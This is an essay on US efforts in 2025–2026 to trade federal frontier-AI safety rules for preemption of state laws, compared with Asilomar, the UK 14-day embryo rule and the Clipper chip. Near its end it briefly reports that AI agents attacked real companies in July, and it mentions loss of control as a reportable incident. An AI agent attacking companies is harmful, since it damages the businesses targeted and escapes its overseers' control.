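That fall, people from both camps discussed a "grand bargain" at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. Leicht wrote in *A Coalition For The Future* that few people he met there would have rejected the deal if they could have made it law themselves. But many remembered the fight over SB 1047 and suspected that the other side was trying to trick them.

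Dean Ball published a version of the bargain at about the same time. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht described one of the main contributions of Ball's version as turning California's SB 53 into federal law in return for preemption. Leicht supported the idea but thought Ball offered safety advocates too little. He would have added at least light testing before release, or some regulation of AI companies as a whole. Under his deal, safety advocates would keep the federal rules narrow and accept preemption on some subjects beyond frontier safety.

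Leicht's main argument was that both camps should settle before the November 2026 elections. As AI entered people's lives, he expected voters to worry about their jobs and children, and politicians to play to those fears. The resulting laws would do little about catastrophic risks. Safety advocates might gain on accelerationists and still lose influence, because the argument between the two camps would become a small part of AI politics. He thought that neither alarming incidents nor a popular movement would change this.

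### What safety advocates would give up

Safety advocates had two reasons to refuse. If they accepted, they would lose allies, since groups that had helped them defeat the moratorium would see them bargaining away laws on other subjects. They would also give up existing state laws in return for a federal law that Congress might weaken at the last minute.

A made-up example shows why Ball's offer was hard to accept. Suppose safety advocates value all state AI laws at 100 points, of which SB 53 and laws like it account for 60. Ball's trade keeps the 60 and, to simplify, gives up the rest. If they refuse, they keep everything unless Congress later preempts the states and offers nothing, which has probability q. They should accept only if

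60 > (1 − q) × 100,

so q must be above 40%. After a 99 to 1 vote in the Senate, few people would have put it that high. If the federal rules were worth 90 points, q would need to be only a little above 10%. Leicht reached much the same conclusion without the numbers. He thought the danger to SB 53 was too small to make safety advocates risk their coalition, so the federal half of the deal had to be stronger.

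He also thought the coalition was worth less than its members believed. He doubted that the other groups would fight for a clause on frontier AI when a child safety bill was close to passing and someone demanded the clause's removal. He recommended private talks, with organizations voicing "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal. This might get a law passed, but it would not produce a text that both camps had openly endorsed, and allies who found out would have good reason to feel deceived.

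### The executive order and its exceptions

The administration meanwhile tried again to win preemption without offering a trade. In November 2025, Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language to block state AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill but dropped it (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

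Trump then signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. The draft was to exempt state laws on child safety, on data centers and other computing infrastructure, and on how state governments buy and use AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposed law, so they did not protect states from the lawsuits.

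The technology industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some Trump supporters opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, objected to a related Federal Communications Commission effort. Preemption therefore divided the right as well as the two AI camps. Jung, of the free-market group TechFreedom, concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise in Congress.

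### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft with four other members, two from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as risks that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

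The draft would also have required developers to report incidents and undergo audits twice a year, and it would have protected whistleblowers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The auditors would have been licensed "independent verification organizations". Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI, the federal model-testing center, would certify them. The draft would have written CAISI into law and given it $300 million over three years, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. That was about ten times its budget at the time.

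In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, although they could still regulate how people used the models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) adds that the draft would displace a California law that requires developers of any size to summarize their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated images, video and audio.

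This was recognizably the trade that Ball and Leicht had proposed, with stronger federal rules than Ball had offered. Safety groups still objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it as written. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

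### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier part of the draft and narrowing its preemption, according to Capitol Releases. The same six members introduced the revised draft as H.R. 9925 on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, using dollar amounts measured over the previous 36 months. Each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

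| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's risks by the time of release. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance. Report risks from internal use, normally every three months. |
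| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge at least every six months whether the safeguards are adequate |

Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

The bill would also close the gap in SB 53 by counting a loss of control as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt. But the government could raise but not lower the 10²⁶ threshold, so if companies learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, officials would have to ask Congress to change the law.

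The most ambitious part of the bill is its plan for verifiers, who would check whether a company follows its own rules and also judge whether those rules are good enough. Under the Illinois law and the accord that companies signed at the White House, outsiders check only whether the company follows its rules. Verifiers would need a federal license and independence from the AI industry, and could lose the license if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Developers would still choose their own verifiers, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

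The verifier tests whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the answer depends on the forecasts that divide the camps. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a model will bring benefits worth 20 days of progress and a catastrophe would set progress back 10,000 days. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% counts the risk as 100 days and fails the model, while one who puts it at 0.01% counts the risk as one day and passes it. Accelerationists and safety advocates could therefore both vote for this standard and expect opposite results. Sunstein noticed the same pattern in laws that told regulators to do what was "feasible".

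Finally, the secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final one would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

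An accelerationist would probably dislike this power but might like the clause that limits it. The clause would bar every other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophe except through this procedure. The administration had recently made Anthropic suspend two models under export controls, with no comparable process. The clause might not have prevented that, because the government could have given a reason other than imminent catastrophe.

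### What happened to preemption

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules for AI developers on three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate people who use AI, and decide how their own agencies use it. California could probably keep its law on training data, which the June draft would have overridden.

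But the three-year limit is gone, so preemption, though narrower, would be permanent unless Congress changed the law. It would also cover more companies than the federal duties do. A developer that used fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have no federal duties under the Act, and no state could require it to publish its risks or report incidents. Trade groups had complained that SB 53 exempted small but capable developers, and the Act could leave those developers without any rule on either subject.

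Reactions were warmer than in June. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI audits, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted improvements. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, endorsed it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the outside checks but still opposed the preemption. It also complained that the sponsors had left out whistleblower protections.

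That omission is hard to explain, because a forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, described whistleblower protection as the best-designed part of the June draft. Employees could report an incident through the same confidential channel as any member of the public, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it. California's protections would probably remain in force, since retaliation is not among the three preempted subjects.

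### The Senate talks and the SAFE AI Act

In September, after the AI companies' leaders had called for a slowdown, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

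The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. By mid-September, the senators had published no text, and nobody had settled how much power the government would have. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick way forward. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the fall recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. Congress passed none before the elections.

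On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a different bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let the government stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy wanted outside checks on the companies' work and freedom for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

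The three House texts agree on several practices.

| Practice | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July | SAFE AI Act outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes |
| Check by outsiders | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Yes |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Yes |

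The harder terms still differ, and the Senate's are only those that Reuters reported.

| Term | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Three subjects, permanently | Overrides state AI laws | None. States may go further. |
| Who runs the tests | Companies test their own models, and private organizations check the results and safeguards | Disputed. Klobuchar wants government experts involved. | Companies show their work to outside reviewers |
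| Power to stop a model | Temporary orders against an imminent catastrophe | Power to block the release of certain unsafe models | Emergency orders against an immediate danger |
| Penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day, and possibly prison | Not reported | Civil penalties |

Maloy, a Republican, supported the federal safety rules in the SAFE AI outline without getting preemption in return, apparently because she values state authority. Her support shows that such rules can attract votes from both parties even when they are not part of a bargain. But she is not known as an accelerationist, so this falls short of an agreement between the two camps.

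### Who supports which half

OpenAI came closest to accepting both halves. In September Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). It was the first time the company had endorsed a federal requirement for outside assessment. But Lehane supported only parts of the bill, so OpenAI's position on emergency orders is unclear.

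Anthropic went further that month, demanding mandatory testing and government power to block unsafe models. These demands are close to the Senate's reported terms on safety.

Andreessen Horowitz mainly wants the preemption half of the bargain. Its program for Congress asks for preemption of state rules on model development, but it would have developers publish only basic facts, far less than the risk reports and audits in all three House texts.

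The White House also wants a single federal standard, but Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the administration as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Trump later accepted outside auditors in a voluntary accord, so he may object more to making audits mandatory than to the audits themselves. Most safety groups hold nearly the opposite position, supporting the federal requirements but objecting to preemption, and each side still wants its half of the bargain while conceding less in return.

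### Do such rules protect large companies?

Accelerationists often say that safety rules favor established companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that startups can't. OpenAI's support for audits makes this charge more plausible, because a company rarely asks for a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors.

The sponsors reply that small companies are exempt. Rep. Jay Obernolte said in a statement from his office that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". The thresholds are mostly consistent with that. A company that just qualifies as a large developer spends about $333 million a year on AI. If the yearly audit and paperwork cost $3 million, a hypothetical figure, they would add less than 1% to that spending. The requirement to use costly verifiers applies only to companies that spend ten times as much on AI. Because the bill preempts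 state rules on the same subjects, small developers could also escape some state requirements.

The reply is weaker on two points. First, any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish risk reports and report incidents, however small its revenue. Second, large companies could influence what verifiers look for, since they would be the verifiers' only customers at first. A startup that grew large would then have to meet standards its competitors had helped to shape. The bill's rules on verifiers' independence should limit this, but nobody knows yet how well they would work. On balance, the charge is a good reason to watch the verifiers closely, but not to reject audits for companies that spend billions.

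### Super PACs

Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In 2025 Leicht counted $200 million in super PACs on the accelerationist side. Leading the Future started with $100 million, and Meta set up its own committee for state elections. On the other side, Carson and the former Republican representative Chris Stewart founded Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy arm $20 million in February 2026.

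Leicht thought the accelerationists' money would work mainly as a threat. A lobbyist could call a congressional office, mention the $100 million, and list the safety groups it should stop talking to. Few voters cared about frontier safety, so most offices would have little reason to resist. He doubted that safety advocates could counter this with their own money, because they could not protect every member and many would prefer to stay out of the fight. A deal would let both sides spend their money on something else.

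Spending by either side can discourage compromise. Leading the Future made an early example of Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's safety law. Roll Call reported that in June, ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She was then negotiating federal rules that ARI partly wanted. A member of Congress might reasonably conclude that any position on AI would attract hostile advertising.

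Despite the threat, nine House members put their names to one of the bills or outlines. It is also hard to know what the money is meant to achieve, because OpenAI backed mandatory audits while its president helped fund the network most hostile to state safety laws. A lawmaker who gives Leading the Future's donors part of what they want can't be sure the attacks will end.

### After the elections

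Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections, starting in January. AI was rarely the main campaign issue, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), though technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote.

Leicht's forecasts have a mixed record. He was right that accelerationists were near the height of their power in 2025, since they have not won preemption and the party that mostly opposed it will now control Congress. He also expected child safety to crowd out frontier safety, and Cruz did cancel a committee session on AI before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety.

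Leicht was too pessimistic about the political effect of alarming incidents. After AI agents attacked real companies in July, the Senate majority leader was discussing a power to block releases, which goes well beyond the light testing Leicht considered the minimum safety advocates could accept. The main bills concerned catastrophic risk, the subject he thought would be marginal. Safety advocates who refused to settle in 2025 have since seen better offers. Ball would have given them something like SB 53 in exchange for broad preemption, while the FRONTIER Act would provide licensed verifiers and emergency orders in exchange for preemption on three subjects. But these offers have not become law, and Leicht's warning that politics would become harder after the elections can't be judged until the new Congress meets.

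He also pointed out that a bill from one party was unlikely to pass the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. That still holds, and Trump can veto whatever passes. A Democratic Congress can block preemption but can hardly impose safety rules on its own.

As of early December 2026, neither chamber appears to have voted on any of these bills. The FRONTIER Act is in committee, the SAFE AI Act has an outline but no text, and the senators have not announced a deal. Any bills that have not passed will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. By then the New York and Illinois laws will have taken effect alongside California's, and safety advocates will have more to lose by accepting preemption.

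## Three earlier disputes: recombinant DNA, embryo research and encryption

None of the AI agreements described so far is more than a few years old, so nobody knows which will last. Three older disputes have had decades to play out. In the 1970s biologists argued about moving genes between species. In the 1980s people in Britain argued about experiments on human embryos, and in the 1990s the US government argued with much of the computer industry about encryption. Each time, someone proposed a rule meant to be acceptable to people with opposing views. The first two rules lasted and the third failed.

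Such comparisons already influence AI policy. RAND examined genetic engineering, encryption, nuclear technology and the internet because people were using analogies like these to justify proposals for governing AI.

### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice genes from one species into another, making recombinant DNA. They cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA with an enzyme, mixed in DNA from another species, such as a frog, and put the new loop into a bacterium, which copied it each time it divided. They usually used *E. coli*. Many strains of it live in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease, so biologists worried that an engineered strain might escape and spread.

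In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), eleven scientists, some of whom had invented recombinant DNA methods, asked their colleagues to defer two types of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only that people think carefully first. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research. They also called for a conference early the next year, which gave the pause a review date.

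The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* calls this the first time researchers of any kind had voluntarily paused a new line of work. It helped that few people had to agree. Only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the work, according to Cernea Clark's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (2025).

### How graded containment worked

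The roughly 150 people who met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, disagreed about the danger. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he heckled, saying that nobody could even measure the risks. According to Cobb's *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), he thought there was no danger and that everyone should get on with their experiments.

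In the organizers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) acknowledged that their assessments of the risks "may differ", but wrote that few people, if any, thought the work entirely safe. They proposed matching the strength of containment to the estimated risk, whatever scale of risk people settled on.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
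|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking in the laboratory |
| Low | Combining bacteria that don't normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Putting uncharacterized DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, inward airflow, bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
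| High | Some work with organisms that cause disease | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air |
| Too serious for now | DNA from the most dangerous microbes, toxin genes, large cultures that could make harmful products | Wait for better containment |

Besides physical barriers, the scientists relied on biological containment, using microbes that can barely survive outside a laboratory. They could alter *E. coli* so that it needed nutrients rarely found in nature, for example, or died in sunlight. Even a slight handicap helps. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, calculated that an engineered bacterium that made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural rival would fall to one in a million within 207 generations. That takes eight or nine days if a generation lasts an hour.

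An example shows why people who disagreed about the danger could accept the same rule. Suppose that on an open bench, one experiment in ten lets a microbe escape. A worried scientist thinks an escaped microbe has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an epidemic, so the risk per experiment is 1 in 1,000. A doubtful scientist puts the chance after an escape at one in a million, so the risk is only 1 in 10 million. Now suppose everyone works in a safety cabinet. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) estimated that cabinets could reduce exposure by a factor of 10,000. The worried scientist's estimate then falls to

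1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million,

which is the risk the doubtful scientist saw on the open bench. They still disagree about the microbe by a factor of 10,000, but both can let the experiment go ahead. The doubtful scientist has to pay for a cabinet that seems unnecessary, which is a much smaller loss than a ban.

The rule also treated every risk rating as temporary. Precautions would start strict, and new evidence could move an experiment up or down the scale. Each scientist could therefore accept the first version, expecting the evidence to prove him right.

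### From Asilomar to federal rules

The advice from Asilomar was voluntary. NIH thought scientists were mostly following it but expected compliance to weaken over time. In June 1976 it issued guidelines for all the recombinant DNA research it funded, and anyone who broke them could lose their funding.

Settling the details took more than a year. An NIH committee produced one draft, received many letters complaining that it was too lax and some that it was too strict, and appointed a new group to revise it. The members then compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. The final rules were stricter than Asilomar's. For instance, the Asilomar text required only minimal containment for putting a harmless piece of a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The final rules required P3 or P4, the two highest of NIH's four containment levels, for the same experiment.

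At a workshop in June 1977, experts agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA couldn't make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some altogether. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), it kept revising the rules about every three months. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a public meeting where the committee voted on it. An official then made the final decision.

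By 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated harm. Talbot, an NIH official, concluded that people had at first overestimated the hazards. Nothing went wrong after NIH relaxed its precautions either, which suggests that Talbot was right, at least about the common experiments, and weakens the reply a safety advocate could make, that the precautions had prevented harm. Berg and his colleagues had allowed in 1975 that they might be overestimating the hazards, so NIH could loosen the rules without anyone having to admit defeat.

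### What the biologists left out

Nearly all the people at Asilomar were scientists, though NIH also counted 16 members of the press and four lawyers. The public got involved later, sometimes angrily. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied them. The board included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions, and the council agreed.

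NIH also added laypeople to its own committee, which had started with 14 members, all scientists. By the end of 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar subjects. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, had feared that the lay members wouldn't understand the science, but he came to think that they calmed the politics. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff raised a harder objection when he said that an agency that paid for most of this research shouldn't also regulate it.

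The organizers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. A treaty banning them was about to take effect and seemed to have dealt with the problem. But Cobb writes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons program, and that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

Finally, the guidelines did not bind private companies. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor of either chamber. One early bill, drafted by Fredrickson's staff, would have set temporary federal rules that preempted local ones, much like the first version of the 2026 bargain over AI. NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees with it by 1983. National Library of Medicine historians write that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their own powers to make private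 laboratories comply, so compliance may not have been entirely voluntary.

### Doubts about the usual story

People often describe Asilomar as a success story about responsible scientists. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that argues for regulating AI, uses it to show that strict controls needn't hold back research. The paper credits the scientists with decades of progress without one documented public health incident.

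Historians are less sure. Cernea Clark reported that Luis Campos of Rice University, a leading expert on the Asilomar meeting, has described three competing versions of it. In the first, the meeting is a model of self-government. In the second, scientists alarmed the public for nothing and disrupted their own work. In the third, a self-serving elite headed off proper oversight.

Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, supports part of the third version. He thinks the scientists eventually chose to reform themselves because they feared harsher action by the federal government. He also reports that Stanford University and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Paul Berg, who led the organizers, was horrified to find out a few weeks before the meeting. If the news had come out then, the effort would have looked like a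 way to get rich.

In *Taking responsibility* (2025), J. Benjamin Hurlbut calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" precedent and argues that scientific self-regulation may secure public acceptance for a time but eventually breeds distrust. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats the meeting partly as a performance, in which scientists took responsibility by being seen to talk about it. The two ideas fit together, since people who suspect a performance will be harder to convince the next time.

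These doubts concern the scientists' motives and who got to decide. Graded containment still let people who disagreed about a danger follow the same rule. If Cobb is right, though, the agreement depended partly on the threat of government regulation. Watson's side accepted containment because the alternative would probably have been worse.

### Fourteen days

Britain's dispute over embryo research was about what an embryo is, so no experiment could settle it. After doctors began creating embryos outside the body to treat infertility, the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. In 1984 the committee recommended letting scientists study a human embryo for up to 14 days after fertilization, and Parliament put that limit into law in 1990. Research must stop sooner if the embryo develops a primitive streak, the first visible sign of the line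 along which a body will form.

People disagreed about the moral status of the embryo. Some believed it was a person from fertilization and that no research was permissible. Others saw it as a cluster of cells and saw no reason for a limit. Many were in between and felt that an embryo mattered more as it grew. The 14-day rule didn't require anyone to give up these beliefs. Those in the middle could justify the limit with biology, because at about this stage an embryo loses the ability to split into twins and can become at most one individual. Those who saw only cells could accept the limit because it made the research legal and easier to defend in public.

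Warnock thought it mattered most that anyone could check whether the 14-day rule was being followed. She said that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. She admitted that the exact number was arbitrary, though the committee had reasons for choosing it. A rule against research on embryos "with moral status" would have left every laboratory to argue again about which embryos qualified.

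Still, one side never accepted the rule. Three members of Warnock's committee dissented because they opposed all embryo research. People who shared their view lost the vote in Parliament, and at best they could credit the limit with being firm.

### When scientists reached the line

For 25 years after 1990, the limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for nearly two weeks. In the earlier illustration's terms, c was close to zero. Then, in 2016, Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz of the University of Cambridge grew human embryos for 13 days.

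Zernicka-Goetz said a longer limit would help scientists learn why development goes wrong, but she wanted no change without a consensus among the public, ethicists and scientists. The fertility expert Simon Fishel wanted a limit of about 28 days and thought the benefits for medicine would be enormous, BioEdge reported. In 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its blanket ban on embryo research beyond 14 days.

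The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), eventually sided with Fishel. In 2024 it recommended that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Researchers hope to learn more about miscarriage and genetic conditions from the third and fourth weeks of development, which they can hardly observe now. The authority's chief executive, Peter Thompson, conceded that scientific possibility alone was not a sufficient reason to change the law. In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, he also mentioned a newer problem with the law. It counts days from fertilization, but scientists can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilization.

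The two sides also disagree about what the public wants. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* describes a study whose participants largely backed a longer limit. The campaign group Right To Life UK, which opposes a longer limit, accused the HFEA of ignoring "overwhelming opposition" to embryo banking and to looser safeguards on embryo experiments. Those proposals were separate from the longer limit, so the study is better evidence of what people think about the limit. But people who object to all embryo research won't change their minds because of a survey.

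As of mid-2026 the law had not changed. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule for human embryo research* sets out a four-part project intended to inform new legislation. The council's report was expected that autumn, according to minutes the HFEA (2026) published in July. In a briefing on fertility law, the council warned that if Britain failed to act, it could lose its competitive edge and the public's trust in science. Accelerationists make the same argument about competitiveness in AI.

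Opponents of embryo research had reason to fear that scientists would respect the limit until they were able to exceed it and then ask for a new one. The proposed extension would double the limit. But Parliament would have to vote for it openly, after years of public argument, and British scientists have meanwhile had to stop at 14 days. The NIH moved faster, changing its rules within 30 months of issuing them. Rules that are so easy to revise suit people who trust the officials in charge, but a limit written into law gives more protection to people who don't.

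### The Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. By the early 1990s, good encryption was becoming cheap enough for ordinary telephones and computers. Companies and privacy advocates welcomed this, but the police feared that wiretaps would become useless. In April 1993 the US government proposed what looked like a compromise. It would offer the public Clipper, a chip with strong encryption, and keep a copy of each chip's key. It called this arrangement key escrow.

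A call between two Clipper phones worked like this:

1. The phones agreed on a new secret key for that call and used it to scramble the conversation.
2. The caller's chip encrypted a copy of the call's key with a permanent key unique to that chip.
3. The chip sent this encrypted copy at the start of the call, together with its own identification number and a checksum, a short number for detecting errors or tampering.
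4. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to unscramble the call if it was wrong.
5. If the police had legal authority to tap the call, they could read the identification number and ask two government agencies for the chip's permanent key. Each agency held half of it, so neither could listen in alone.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around step 4. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random block of data would pass the test about once in 65,536 attempts. A sender could have a computer generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 40 minutes on average on Blaze's equipment, and send that block in place of the real one. The receiving chip would accept it and unscramble the message, but the police would find meaningless data where the key should have been.

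The flaw would let two people have a conversation that the police couldn't unscramble, as The New York Times (1994) reported, but it didn't let outsiders listen in. With this flaw, Clipper might be no more useful to the government than products already on the market. NIST (1994), the federal standards institute, replied that the chip still met its basic goal of secure communication with lawful wiretaps, and that private users could choose whether to buy it.

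The flaw Blaze found embarrassed the government, but the scheme had more serious problems. This one could have been fixed with a 32-bit checksum, which would have made the search take 65,536 times as long, or about five years at the same speed.

### Why the midpoint pleased nobody

Clipper offered the public privacy from criminals while giving the police access. Privacy advocates objected to this apparent compromise because they also worried about the government, and a key in government hands was what they feared. Splitting the key between two agencies helped only if one would refuse an improper request. The government had also kept the encryption method secret, so most experts couldn't examine it.

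Clipper didn't give the police what they needed either, because it was voluntary and a careful criminal could buy something else. To make it work, the government would have had to ban other encryption, which it said it wasn't proposing. Executives suspected that it would eventually do so anyway, and feared that a federal standard was a first step toward requiring the technology in their products and exports. Accelerationists have a similar fear that a modest safety rule will lead to a stricter one. Foreign companies also had little reason to buy a phone that the American government could unlock.

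The ACM, a society of computing professionals, gave law enforcement, national security and privacy a chapter each in its report on the dispute (ACM, 1994). A single chip could hardly satisfy all three interests. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and within a few years the government had moved on to other ways of getting access to keys. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption*, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists argued that any such system would cost more and be less secure than ordinary encryption, because thieves could target the store of other people's keys (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998).

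Graded containment had worked because a laboratory can be more or less secure, and each extra barrier reduced the risk that worried scientists. Clipper had no comparable scale, because reducing the chance of government access would have made the chip less useful to the police by the same amount. Any gain for one side was a loss for the other. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* still called the proposal "highly controversial" almost two decades later.

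### The four questions

| Question | Recombinant DNA | Fourteen-day limit | Clipper chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did both sides endorse the same text? | Mostly. Scientists who saw little danger signed or accepted it, but the public had no part in it at first. | Partly. Opponents of all embryo research voted against it. | No. The government wrote it alone. |
| Did agreement survive the details? | Yes, after complaints from both directions | Yes, because the rule was already a number | There was no agreement to test, and a detail let users escape it |
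| Did it cost each side something? | Yes. Doubters paid in time and equipment, and the worried had to accept experiments with a gut bacterium. | Opponents gave up a ban. Researchers gave up almost nothing until about 2016. | Yes, which is why neither side wanted it |
| Was it carried out, and did it last? | Yes, though NIH soon loosened it | Yes, since 1990, but scientists and the regulator now want to extend it | No |

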